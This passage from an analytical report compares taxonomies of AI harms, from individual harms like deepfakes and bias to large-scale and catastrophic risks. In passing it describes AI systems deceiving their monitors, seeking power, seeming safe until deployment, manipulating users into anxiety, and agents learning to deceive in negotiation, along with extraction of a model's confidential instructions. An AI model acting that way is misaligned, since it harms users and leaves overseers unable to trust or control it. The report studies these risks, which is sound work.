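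This is the closest the taxonomy comes to sorting by scale, but the levels apply only to misinformation and don't appear in the table. The table lists fraud and polarisation under the same heading, without showing that fraud can ruin a single person while polarisation has to involve a large part of a society. Readers who wanted only the large-scale risks would have to pick them out themselves.

The levels matter most for remedies. Bird and colleagues think that changing one system can sometimes fix a local harm, but that harms to a community or society require many groups to act at once. For example, a watermark can show that a picture is synthetic and may deter some misuse, but it doesn't help an artist who has lost clients.

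Bird and colleagues cover only "immediate" risks, and for lack of space they also leave out indirect harms, such as the environmental damage from building the models. They describe the possible effects of this damage on poorer communities as severe, so the omission doesn't imply that they consider it minor.

### Five kinds of harm

A taxonomy can also group risks mainly by the kind of harm. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 papers and other documents to identify the harms that computing researchers describe. Their review covers all algorithmic systems, including search engines and voice assistants, not just general-purpose AI.

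They searched a large database of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "representational harm", which gave them 85 papers. Citations and further searches added 125 sources, and they rejected 38 that were unsuitable or unavailable. Two researchers then recorded every harm that the remaining works described. The team grouped these into five types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Sub-types | Initial codes |
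|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" shows disproportionately many Black women | 6 | 14 |
| Allocative | A system withholds resources or opportunities from a group | Advertisers hide housing ads from people of some races | 2 | 11 |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | A voice assistant misunderstands some accents | 3 | 10 |
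| Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control | A man uses a car's app to interfere with his ex-girlfriend's air conditioning | 4 | 66 |
| Societal | Systems damage knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Bots create the illusion that a large majority holds some opinion | 5 | 68 |

Quality-of-service harm is the least familiar of these. In one study, speech recognition got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black speakers had to repeat themselves or change how they spoke, and some felt that the product was not for people like them. This was a harm even though nobody denied them a job or a loan and the software did not insult them. If an employer used the same software to assess video applications, its errors could also keep Black applicants from getting a job, which would be an allocative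 harm.

The "initial codes" are the separate descriptions of harm that the team found before it merged them. The first three types account for only 35 of the 169 codes, and the other two for 134. Bias researchers already had names for the first three, and two of those names were among the search terms. The team defined interpersonal and societal harms only while sorting the codes. The best-known categories are thus the ones researchers agree on most, and they cover a fairly small part of the possible harms. The "interpersonal" type covers both a stalking victim and a person whose phone infers that she is pregnant, though their cases have little in common.

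Shelby and colleagues chose few headings because they were writing for product teams who may know little about the subject. They accept that the types overlap, and they found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles.

Only the societal type depends on scale, since the other four are defined by the nature of the harm and have no minimum size. Shelby and colleagues describe societal harm as the large-scale effect of algorithmic systems, which people often feel only indirectly and which may not come from any single incident. Misinformation that leads one man to take the wrong medicine harms his health, a sub-type of interpersonal harm. The same falsehood can be a societal harm if it spreads widely enough, though Shelby and colleagues do not say how widely.

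The sources were mostly English-language academic works with a Western outlook, and the team finished collecting them in July 2022. Shelby and colleagues warn that some harms may be missing from the scholarly literature, and that relying on a list of harms may keep people from imagining new ones.

### A list for the public

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy intended for journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens. The work started from incidents rather than papers, using the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI and other automated systems. The repository's old categories had become hard to manage, so a working group of more than 25 volunteers designed new ones.

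The resulting taxonomy has 69 specific harms, each with a short definition, grouped into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. Annotators can assign as many harms to an incident as apply. They mark a harm "actual" if public sources state that it occurred and "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. Unlike Bird and colleagues' "observed", these labels apply to a single incident, so the same harm can be actual in one incident and potential in another.

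Some harms can occur on a small or a large scale. Abercrombie and colleagues classify "personal health deterioration" as a physical harm and "damage to public health" as a societal one. They note that the second is likely when the first happens to many people, but they don't specify how many.

The group tested its definitions by having members classify the same incidents separately and then compare their answers. Between February and April 2024 they made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which in its basic form is

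α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If annotators disagreed 20% of the time and chance would produce 50% disagreement, alpha would be 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. Abercrombie and colleagues used low scores to find unclear definitions, which they then rewrote, but they don't report the scores.

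They call this crowdsourced testing, but only the working group took part, and they acknowledge that nobody outside it had tried the taxonomy. This is a serious gap for one meant for the public, because people who have spent months arguing about a definition will apply it more consistently than a journalist who sees it for the first time. Thirty-nine incidents is also a small sample for 69 harms, so some of the definitions probably had little or no testing.

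### Who, what harm, and what has to happen first

Lists of harms usually omit how each harm could happen. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) proposes a short form for each risk, with questions about who is at risk, what harm follows, and what has to happen for that harm to occur.

A card names five possible groups of people. Model providers offer access to the model, developers work with it, consumers read its output, and publishers share that output. External groups are the people the text describes, and they are especially vulnerable because they may not know the text exists. The kinds of harm are the five from Shelby and colleagues, plus legal harm for output that is illegal to create or own.

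Unlike Bird and colleagues' table, the cards link each person to a harm. The example card for hate speech lists psychological harm to the reader, social harm to the group under attack and legal harm to the publisher. Psychological harm isn't one of the six official kinds, so the card doesn't follow the scheme strictly. The publisher is at risk only after sharing the text without disowning it, whereas the text alone is enough for the other two harms.

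The most useful part of a card is the question of what has to happen before harm occurs. Another example card covers a model that reveals its confidential instructions. This causes harm only if somebody outside the company extracts the instructions, realises they are genuine and then acts on them. Each step is a chance to prevent the harm, and an entry that said only "information leaks" would include none of them.

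The cards also have a stricter entry requirement than the taxonomies. Each card needs a credible citation or a clear example of how the risk causes harm, and the published starter set omits risks that the literature mentions without support. This suits a company checking a product, but it would exclude some of the risks that Bird and colleagues added because nobody had studied them.

### One sexual deepfake in four schemes

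Suppose a man takes a former colleague's holiday photos, uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of her and sends it to a dozen people at her office. She isn't famous, and nobody else ever sees it. (A platform where thousands of people do the same is a different problem, which belongs with the question of when individual harm becomes systemic.)

| Scheme | Entries that fit |
|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues | "Sexual images" and "Likeness reproduction" |
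| Shelby and colleagues | Technology-facilitated violence, along with privacy violation, loss of control and diminished well-being |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | At least eight harms: impersonation, objectification, harassment, anxiety or depression, trauma, defamation, loss of dignity, loss of privacy |
| Risk Cards | A new card, since the published ones cover language models |

In Bird and colleagues' scheme, the man is a user and the recipients are affected parties, but the woman is harder to place. They define data subjects as people who appear in the training images, so she is one if the man retrained a model on her photos. If he uploaded one photo for an existing model to alter, she is strictly only an affected party. When they discuss deepfakes, though, they use "image subject" for anyone the picture shows, which is the more sensible reading.

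Bird and colleagues also count as victims the people whose pictures taught the model to draw naked bodies, a group most people would overlook. These people, some of them sex workers, had no say in this and earned nothing from it. The researchers found a website that hosts models trained on individual sex workers, celebrities and public figures so that customers can generate "personalised" pornography. In the office case, the picture may well combine one woman's face with what the model learned from another woman's body.

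Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy has the clearest single category for the case. It lists creating sexual images without consent as technology-facilitated violence, alongside stalking and blackmail rather than false news. This seems to me the right description of what the man is doing, since the picture would humiliate the woman even if every recipient knew it was fake.

If she lost her job over it, however, the loss would fit their allocative type badly, because that type covers systems that deny resources to disadvantaged groups, and here her employer would make the decision. They also list a wider cultural harm, the normalising of sexual activity without consent, but one picture in one office can contribute very little to it.

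Abercrombie and colleagues describe the woman's experience in the most detail, but a campaigner who read only their headings would probably misapply two of them. They define "sexualisation" as sexual interest in a technology, so it doesn't cover her case. "Personality rights loss" means losing control over the commercial use of one's identity, so it applies only if somebody makes money from the picture. Defamation depends on whether the picture creates a false belief about her. Whether the other harms are classed as actual or potential depends on what public sources report.

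A risk card would have to distinguish when each harm begins. The woman arguably loses control over her own likeness as soon as the picture exists. Her humiliation begins when she learns of it, and the damage to her reputation begins when somebody believes it. The man needs her photos, a model that will generate the picture and a way to reach her colleagues. A developer could block the request, and an email provider might stop the message. A watermark would help her prove the picture is fake, which protects her reputation but doesn't undo the humiliation.

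If the card followed the one for hate speech, it would also list the man as a publisher at risk of legal harm, so his prosecution would appear beside her distress. Recording every party's legal risk makes sense for a company that wants to know its own exposure, but not for anyone who wants to know whom to protect.

### Whom a topic list hides, and what a stakeholder list misses

The moderators are the clearest example of why it helps to ask about stakeholders. If they do their job well, the worst pictures never reach the public, which would look like a success in a list of harmful outputs. People notice the harm to the moderators only if they ask who had to look at the pictures first.

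Bird and colleagues cite a 2023 report that the clothing company Levi's would test AI-generated models to "increase diversity". More varied faces in advertisements are progress under a heading such as "stereotypes". But if a company generates pictures of Black models instead of hiring any, Black models lose paid work, a harm that can be recognized only by knowing who gets paid.

Stakeholders also differ in how well they can defend themselves. A well-known artist can sue a company that copies her style, while a poor one may not be able to afford a lawyer. An opt-out from training helps only artists who know that the training is happening. Tools for detecting deepfakes are less accurate for some races and genders, so some victims may find it harder than others to prove that the content is fake. Bird and colleagues give this unequal detection its own row.

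Sorting risks by who is harmed works less well when no particular person is the victim. Bird and colleagues worry about synthetic pictures flooding the places where people get their information, and note that this risk doesn't depend directly on what the pictures show. Suppose each member of a twelve-person jury has a 1% chance of dismissing a genuine video as an AI fake. If the jurors judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If years of exposure to fakes raise each juror's chance to 5%, the figure becomes 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Where a verdict must be unanimous, such jurors could decide many cases.

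It would be very hard to say which fake picture caused this, or which victims of crime would otherwise have won their cases. The loss is a collective harm because video evidence has become less valuable for everyone. A stakeholder column can only list it as "Users, Affected", the same entry as for an ordinary scam.

Damage to nature is even harder to classify, because none of the six groups includes forests or rivers. Bird and colleagues could list the people who live nearby, but that would count only the harm to those people. Abercrombie and colleagues avoid this problem because they sort by type of harm. Their environmental type includes loss of biodiversity, which an annotator can record without naming a human victim.

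## What do taxonomies of large-scale risk cover?

A taxonomy of large-scale risk starts from damage to a whole society and may not mention any particular victim. Uuk and colleagues divide such damage into 13 categories and list 50 sources that contribute to it. They wrote partly for regulators, because the EU AI Act required guidance for model providers by May 2025 and provided for a taxonomy of systemic risks. Risto Uuk, the lead author, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

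### A search that selects for scale

Uuk and colleagues searched the academic databases Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein. Each search combined a term for the technology, such as "artificial intelligence", with a term for the size of the risk, such as "catastrophic risk", "existential harm", "systemic risk" or "societal impact". They took these terms from the AI Act and from eight earlier works on large-scale harm.

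The team tried two versions of the search. The first matched words such as "systemic" and "risk" separately, and the second mostly required them as a phrase. In a May 2024 trial, three reviewers judged 64 of the first version's 478 results relevant (13.4%) and 143 of the second's 576 (24.8%), so the team used the second.

The search terms strongly influenced what the team could find. A paper on hiring software that rejects women across a country would turn up only if it also contained a phrase like "societal impact". "Existential risk" is a standard phrase among philosophers and AI safety researchers, whereas people who study bias tend to write about fairness. The search therefore probably missed more of the work on discrimination than of the work on human extinction.

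The number of documents fell in three steps:

- The search found 1,781 documents.
- Removing duplicates left 1,452.
- Three researchers each screened all the titles and abstracts, and kept 112.
- A closer check left 86.

Of the 26 documents that failed the last check, 16 did not discuss or describe risks, three were not about AI, two had no available full text and one was not academic. Only four failed because they did not discuss large-scale risks, so most of the selection for scale had happened earlier. One of those four is titled *When Brain Computer Interfaces Pose an Existential Risk*, which suggests that the check involved a good deal of judgement. The team acknowledges that its screening was partly subjective.

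The review leaves out several of the best-known works on its subject. Seven of the eight works that supplied its search terms, including the one by Critch and Russell, are not among the final 86. All seven were preprints or reports, which the three databases presumably cover less well than journal articles.

The 86 documents are also older than the title *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* suggests. Fifty-two are from 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. Many of them are about other kinds of AI, such as trading algorithms and autonomous weapons, and one is about the danger of finding an alien AI while searching for extraterrestrial life. Uuk and colleagues describe what scholars have written without judging how plausible it is, so their list isn't evidence that any risk on it is likely.

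### Thirteen categories

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Control | AI acts against human interests, for instance because it has the wrong goals or people can no longer control it |
| Democracy | Democratic processes and trust in institutions erode |
| Discrimination | AI creates or worsens inequality and bias on a large scale |
| Economy | Disruption of the job market, greater inequality of wealth, financial instability, exploitation of workers |
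| Environment | Climate change, pollution and other environmental damage |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violation of human rights and freedoms |
| Governance | AI is so complex and changes so fast that regulation and oversight fail |
| Harms to non-humans | Large-scale harm to animals, and the development of AI that can suffer |
| Information | Large-scale effects on communication and on how people come to know things |
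| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, culture and relationships that may be impossible to undo |
| Power | The people or organisations that control AI gain concentrated military, economic or political power |
| Security | Cyberwarfare, arms races and geopolitical instability |
| Warfare | AI increases the dangers of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons |

The order is alphabetical and implies no ranking. The categories differ in kind. A failure of governance is more a source of risk than a harm, because weak regulation hurts people only through what it allows. "Irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts, so it could apply to most of the other categories. Some categories also overlap, so an election swung by faked videos could belong under democracy, information or fundamental rights.

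Other risks don't fit well into any of the 13 categories. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions public health, and an explanatory passage in the Act adds major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors, but none of the categories is about health or accidents. If a faulty AI system shut down hospitals across a country, the case might go under fundamental rights or security, but neither is an obvious fit.

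Four of the descriptions specify that the harm must be "large-scale", but none gives a number. Uuk and colleagues think most of these risks build up gradually, as climate change does, rather than coming from a single event. That is plausible for inequality or a loss of trust, but less so for the warfare category, where one attack could cause most of the damage.

### Fifty sources of risk

Uuk and colleagues list the sources alphabetically, without grouping them. The groups below are one way to divide them.

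| Group | Number | Sources include |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | 11 | Automating jobs, modifying pathogens, persuading people, surveillance, high-speed trading |
| Flaws in models | 6 | Biased training data, false output, vulnerability to manipulated inputs, opaque workings |
| Goals and autonomy | 7 | Goals that differ from human intentions, seeking power, seeming safe until deployment |
| How people use AI | 6 | Trusting it too much, weak human oversight, use by terrorists or totalitarian regimes |
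| Concentration and connection | 4 | Many organisations using the same model, dependence on a few providers, failures that spread through networks |
| Competition and production | 7 | Development races, geopolitical rivalry, advertising, energy use, exploitation of data workers |
| Difficulty of noticing or governing harm | 9 | Harm that is hard to measure, unclear responsibility, development that outpaces the law |

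The count of fifty entries is generous because some of them overlap. The ability to persuade people and the widespread use of persuasion tools are separate entries, as are goals misaligned with human intentions and indifference to human values. One entry is named "Limitations in model generative accuracy", but it describes convincing deepfakes, which a model produces when it works well.

The larger problem is that the list of sources isn't linked to the list of risks, so a regulator worried about democracy can't look up which of the 50 sources threaten it. The lists also don't show how many papers discuss each entry.

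The paper's abstract names knowledge gaps, the difficulty of recognising harm, and the unpredictable course of AI development as key sources of risk. In the sample quotations, the first two come largely from a single article, *Beyond the Individual* (2021), by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. Smuha argues that an AI practice may harm each person too little to prompt a complaint, and that people who do complain may be unable to prove the cause. These arguments are good, but the paper doesn't show that they are common in the literature.

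Uuk and colleagues call their work a first version. They based it on a rapid review of the 86 papers, many of them not peer-reviewed, and chose the keywords after a brief, unstructured look at the literature. The lack of peer review is a fairly small problem for a list of what scholars worry about, but it would be a serious one if the list were used as evidence that the worries are justified.

Uuk and colleagues planned to read the papers more thoroughly and revise the categories over several rounds. In December 2024, the online record of their paper showed only the version of 24 November, and no later one seems to have appeared. In *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, an undated notice for a talk, Uuk gives the same figures and calls them "early findings".

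### A decision tree about responsibility

Critch and Russell, two computer scientists at Berkeley, classify societal-scale harms by who created the AI and what they expected or intended. They ask up to five yes-or-no questions in a fixed order:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, mainly accountable for creating the AI?
2. Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society?
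3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society?
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone?
5. Were they acting mainly for a state?

The first "no" decides the type, and five "yes" answers lead to the sixth.

| Type | First "no" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Question 1 | Trading algorithms from many companies crash a market |
| 2. Bigger than expected | Question 2 | More than half of young adults come to use an advice chatbot, and groups of friends quit their jobs together |
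| 3. Worse than expected | Question 3 | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious, because anxious users accept more of its suggestions |
| 4. Wilful indifference | Question 4 | A company ignores signs that its profitable system is harming users |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Question 5 | Criminals load delivery drones with explosives |
| 6. State weaponisation | None | A government uses drones for mass killing |

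Each question has only two possible answers, so every societal-scale harm falls into exactly one type. Critch and Russell borrow this approach from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start with a failure they want to avoid and branch on the conditions that could lead to it. If the branches at each step cover every possibility, the whole tree does too.

This is easy to achieve and guarantees very little, as their own example of sorting risks by prime-numbered days shows. The five questions are more useful because different answers call for different remedies.

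The first type is the best example. In one of the paper's fictional stories, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether a job applicant will be arrested within a year. They turn away innocent people who resemble past offenders, and some of those people, now out of work, steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, so they investigate the unemployed more closely and arrest more of them. Those arrests confirm the predictions and make it harder for the same people to find work. Someone who inspected only the algorithm's developer, one employer or one police force wouldn't see the whole loop.

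A second story, the "production web", extends the idea to all of humanity. Companies automate their management because automated firms negotiate and produce faster, and firms that keep human managers go out of business. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until mining, construction, transport and manufacturing can run without human workers or customers. The companies then have no commercial reason to protect human welfare, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. People already depend on the companies for basic needs by the time they agree to stop them. Critch and Russell conclude that regulators would need to monitor how automated companies interact worldwide, because auditing each one separately would not be enough.

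A different remedy, called scope sensitivity, is proposed for the second type. A system would need at least a rough idea of how many copies of it are running, and would usually have to act more cautiously as that number grew. If a chatbot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies do the same, the park becomes terribly crowded.

One weakness of the tree is that it separates the third and fourth types by what the creators expected, which outsiders often can't establish. In the story about the indifferent company, an external auditor finds no proof of wrongdoing because nobody can interpret the system.

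The focus on creators is a bigger problem for general-purpose AI, whose creators and users are usually different people. If a terrorist uses a company's chatbot to plan an attack, the tree leads to one of the first four types because the company intended no harm, even though the fifth type, "criminal weaponisation", sounds like the obvious fit. The attack would fit the fifth type more easily if the terrorist had modified the model, which would arguably make them one of its creators.

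Finally, the types don't indicate what kind of damage occurs. Mass unemployment could be an example of any of the first four, so the tree would be little help to an official who wanted to know which risks threaten the economy.

### Four causes of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, set a higher threshold. They cover events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, including existential risks, from which humanity could not recover. Human extinction is the obvious example, but they also include a permanent dystopia. The three authors, all at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, wrote for a wide audience and sorted the risks by cause:

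- **Malicious use** is the intentional cause. A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen, or a government might use it to monitor everyone and stay in power indefinitely.
- **The AI race** is the "environmental/structural" cause. Competition pushes militaries and companies to release unsafe systems or hand over decisions to AI. "Environmental" refers here to the competitive environment and has nothing to do with nature.
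- **Organisational risks** are the accidental cause. Researchers at OpenAI once reversed the sign of a reward by mistake, and overnight a model that was supposed to become more helpful learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text.
- **Rogue AIs** are the internal cause. An AI system might pursue a badly chosen goal, acquire new goals over time, seek power or deceive the people who monitor it.

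The most distinctive argument is about the AI race, since it doesn't depend on malicious people or malfunctioning systems. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who think that automating their weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, but that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war, so they automate. If five rival powers reasoned this way and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss of control would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, which is far more than the 10% each leader accepted.

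The numbers in the example are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 99%. Leaders who could verify that their rivals were also holding back would have much less reason to gamble. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend international agreements with strong verification. They consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

Much of the paper's other evidence is historical. Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster show that experts can make fatal mistakes without commercial competition, and the gas leak at Bhopal shows what can happen when a company cuts its safety costs. These are good reasons to expect accidents at AI companies. But the thousands of deaths at Bhopal fall far short of extinction, so an argument for that outcome needs further steps. For rogue AI, those steps are mainly reasoning about how systems far more capable than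 today's would behave, and the paper itself describes some of this reasoning as speculative.

The four causes overlap. If a company skips safety tests to beat a competitor and accidentally leaks a dangerous model, which someone then misuses, the harm involves competitive racing, organisational failure and misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, also warns that its categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

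### Dimensions and pathways

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six risks. It describes each along several dimensions instead of giving it a single label, and traces each from a hazard through an event to its consequence. It also sets an unusually specific threshold for a catastrophe, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

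| Risk | Pathway | Intent | Causal path | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A capable model helps an attacker, who releases an agent and causes mass casualties | Intentional | Linear | Internalised |
| Cyberattack | A capable model helps an attacker disable critical infrastructure | Intentional | Linear | Internalised |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI builds weapons and wipes out humanity | Variable | Linear | Internalised |
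| Gradual loss of control | AI replaces workers, who lose their income and then their autonomy | Unintentional | Non-linear | Internalised |
| Environmental damage | Data centres increase the use of carbon-intensive energy | Unintentional | Linear | Externalised |
| Geopolitical conflict | An AI race raises tensions until some trigger starts a war | Unintentional | Non-linear | Externalised |

A linear path is a traceable chain of steps, while a non-linear one involves feedback loops or failures that cascade through a complex system. "Reach" is whether the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity or also affects outsiders. The other four dimensions are whether the danger comes from a model's competence or its failure, whether humans or AI systems act, whether one agent or several interacting agents cause the harm, and whether the harm is direct or results from another effect.

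Two risks with little else in common may therefore need similar precautions. Checking customers' identities, for example, helps against anyone who intends harm, whether they want to build a weapon or hack a power station. The pathways show where to intervene in a particular case. For biological weapons, developers can limit what a design tool can do, and health authorities can prepare for a pandemic. Intervening early in a gradual loss of control is much harder, because the process begins with AI that is good at many tasks, which most customers want. Chin therefore suggests managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

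Some of the ratings are hard to accept. Chin classes the harm from biological weapons as "internalised", but a pandemic would kill mostly people who had nothing to do with the model or the attack. The same is true of human extinction. Chin rates competence in gradual loss of control as "variable" in the text but "competent" in the summary table. Chin also chose three of the six risks partly because their combinations of dimensions were distinct, so the variety in the table doesn't show how varied catastrophic risks are. Chin acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and gives no probabilities.

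*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has three main groups: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It divides systemic risks into "decisive" ones and "accumulative" ones, such as mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge. It covers races and accidents separately, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as two of the four main causes. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) covers only risks that arise when AI systems interact, for instance in an electricity grid. The paper calls its taxonomy a first step and leaves open how coherent a taxonomy of such risks can become.

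### One crash in four taxonomies

The stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, from which prices recovered within half an hour, shows how differently these researchers sort the same event.

Critch and Russell count the crash as an example of the first type, because the algorithms came from many companies and no one was mainly responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under the AI race, as a warning of a "flash war" in which automated defence systems attack each other before anyone can intervene. Chin treats it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the shift to automated trading took years, even though the crash itself took minutes. In Uuk and colleagues' scheme, the crash would belong under the economy, with trading capabilities and high-speed operation among its sources.

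These descriptions are compatible because each covers a different aspect of risk: responsibility, competitive pressure, the route to disaster or the part of society that suffers. But only one of the four taxonomies has "financial risk" as a category.

### Where the large-scale lists disagree

The three main taxonomies also differ in scope.

| Dimension | Uuk and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Hendrycks and colleagues |
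|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI in general, especially general-purpose AI | AI and algorithms of any kind | Present-day AI and AI likely in the near future |
| Cause | Any cause in the reviewed literature | The creators' choices, or the lack of an accountable creator | Misuse, competition, accidents and uncontrolled AI |
| Who is harmed | Societies, economies, animals and possibly AI systems | Societies and humanity | Vast numbers of people, or all of humanity |
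| Scale | Whole societies or economies | Whole societies, including individual harms that are widespread enough | Devastation for vast numbers of people, up to extinction |
| Time horizon | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, from current technology to a fully automated economy | Present-day and near-future systems, with effects that could be permanent |
| Stage of the model's life | Development and use | Creation, release and use | Development, testing, release and use |

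The taxonomies differ most clearly on discrimination and the environment. Uuk and colleagues give each a separate category. Hendrycks and colleagues have no category for either, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* has no heading for either. Chin includes environmental damage but not discrimination. Critch and Russell don't classify risks by kind of harm, but they mention pollution and injustice as possible results of wilful indifference, and their story about arrest predictions deals with discrimination.

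Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a case of bias as evidence for a catastrophic risk. They describe a US healthcare algorithm that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm identified fewer than half of the Black patients who should have received extra care. The case shows how an AI system can pursue a measurable substitute for its real goal. They worry that a far more powerful system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing a bad substitute.

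They also discuss racist and sexist views that AI systems have learned, in a passage on how AI could make today's moral mistakes permanent. Bias therefore comes closer to meeting their threshold if it lasts indefinitely, whereas Uuk and colleagues require only that it be widespread.

A systemic risk, as Uuk and colleagues use the term, must be large in scale, while a catastrophe must also be extremely severe. This difference explains much of the disagreement. Software that slightly lowers the chances of every woman who applies for a job could do harm on a large scale without the harm being extremely severe. Leaving discrimination off lists of catastrophes is therefore defensible, as long as nobody concludes that discrimination is a small problem.

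The environmental case is less clear. Chin argues that emissions from data centres could speed up climate change, which may be catastrophic. But by the paper's figures, the 200 leading digital companies produce 0.8% of the world's energy-related emissions, and AI accounts for only part of that. On this evidence, AI contributes to a possible catastrophe but is unlikely to cause one alone. Whether this counts as a large-scale risk depends on whether a taxonomy includes contributions to a large harm or only harms that AI causes mostly by itself, and none of these works settles the question.

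## Which risks are on both kinds of list, and which on only one?

The mapping below compares the 13 categories from Uuk and colleagues with the 21 language-model risks that Weidinger and colleagues listed in 2021 and the 22 image-generator risks from Bird and colleagues. None of the three papers makes this entry-by-entry comparison, so the mapping is this report's own.

"Yes" means the older list has an entry for the same kind of harm, however many people it affects. "Partly" means that the entry covers only some of the harm, or that the harm comes up only in an entry about something else. The Roman numerals refer to the six areas of the 2021 list. D (discrimination and exclusion), H (harmful misuse) and M (misinformation and disinformation) are the three categories of the image-generator list.

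| Uuk and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | Bird and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Yes: stereotypes, exclusionary norms, worse performance for some groups (I); stereotyped assistants (V); unequal access (VI) | Yes: bias by race, gender, class, disability, religion, age and dialect (D); biased detection of fakes (M) |
| Information | Yes: false information (III); disinformation (IV) | Yes: misleading content, miscommunication (M) |
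| Democracy | Yes: false information (III); disinformation (IV) | Yes: polarisation, socio-political instability (M) |
| Economy | Yes: inequality and worse jobs, undermining creative work (VI) | Yes: job replacement, lost work for creatives, harm to moderators (D) |
| Fundamental rights | Yes: leaked or inferred private information (II); surveillance and censorship (IV) | Yes: privacy infringement (H) |
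| Environment | Yes: environmental cost of running models (VI) | No |
| Security | Partly: leaks of sensitive information (II); code for cyberattacks (IV) | Partly: cybersecurity threats (H) |
| Warfare | Partly: code for weapons (IV) | No |
| Irreversible change | Partly: locking-in of values, inside the entry on exclusionary norms (I) | No |
| Control | No | No |
| Governance | No | No |
| Harms to non-humans | No | No |
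| Power | No | No |

Of the 13 categories of large-scale risk that Uuk and colleagues identify, six have a full match on the 2021 list, three have a partial match and four have none. Those four are loss of control, concentration of power, failures of governance and harms to non-humans. The image-generator list matches fewer categories, all of which the 2021 list also matches.

### The doubtful cells

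The match on warfare is the weakest. Weidinger and colleagues mention autonomous weapon systems in their entry on malicious code, but their invented example is a request for a virus to attack the computers of the Panama Canal's operator, an example that belongs under security. Uuk and colleagues define their warfare category by nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so the description doesn't cover autonomous weapons, although the category's name does. A stricter reader could reasonably change this cell to "no".

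Value lock-in is a closer match. A model trained on the text of one period keeps that period's norms. English speakers used to call an unknown doctor "he" by default, and a model trained only on writing from that time would continue to do so. Weidinger and colleagues worry that such models could hold back social movements trying to change how people speak. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats value lock-in as a separate systemic risk, alongside mass unemployment.

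But the 2021 version of the problem has a fairly simple remedy, which is to train the model on newer text. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which this improved a model's predictions about later language, while making the model larger did not. Uuk and colleagues reserve "irreversible change" for profound changes that may be difficult or impossible to undo. A model that developers can update does not meet that definition, unless society has already changed to suit the model.

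Fundamental rights gets a "yes" in the table partly because the category is broad. If every harm to someone's dignity or safety counted as a violation of rights, nearly every entry on the older lists would match. The table therefore counts only privacy, surveillance and censorship, which are directly linked to a recognised right.

Loss of control is not on Weidinger and colleagues' list, although they describe an experiment that is relevant to it. Two AI agents negotiated with each other in ordinary language and learned to deceive, though no one had designed them to. Someone worried about loss of control would see a system adopting a strategy that its makers never chose. Weidinger and colleagues use the experiment to argue that a chatbot could learn to manipulate its users, so the harm they have in mind is to those users.

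They also touch on a failure of governance. People who get worse service because of their social class or education may have no legal remedy, since discrimination law in many countries doesn't protect those traits. That gap existed before language models, though, whereas the failure Uuk and colleagues describe is that regulators can't keep up with AI because it is too complex and changes too fast.

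The environmental entry mentions damage to ecosystems, but it does not treat animals as victims. Neither older list considers AI systems that could suffer.

### What falls below the threshold

The mapping ignores scale, so it makes the lists look more alike than they are. A "yes" for discrimination means that both lists include it, but Uuk and colleagues include it only when it is large-scale.

In one of the invented dialogues on the 2021 list, a user asks what to do tomorrow and the model replies with slurs and offensive language. Uuk and colleagues could count widespread slurs against a social group as discrimination, but their categories have no obvious place for crude language that targets no group, even if millions of people receive it.

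In another dialogue, a user asks for the address and phone number of a named Facebook employee, and the model gives a home address. This could endanger the employee, but it isn't a large-scale erosion of rights.

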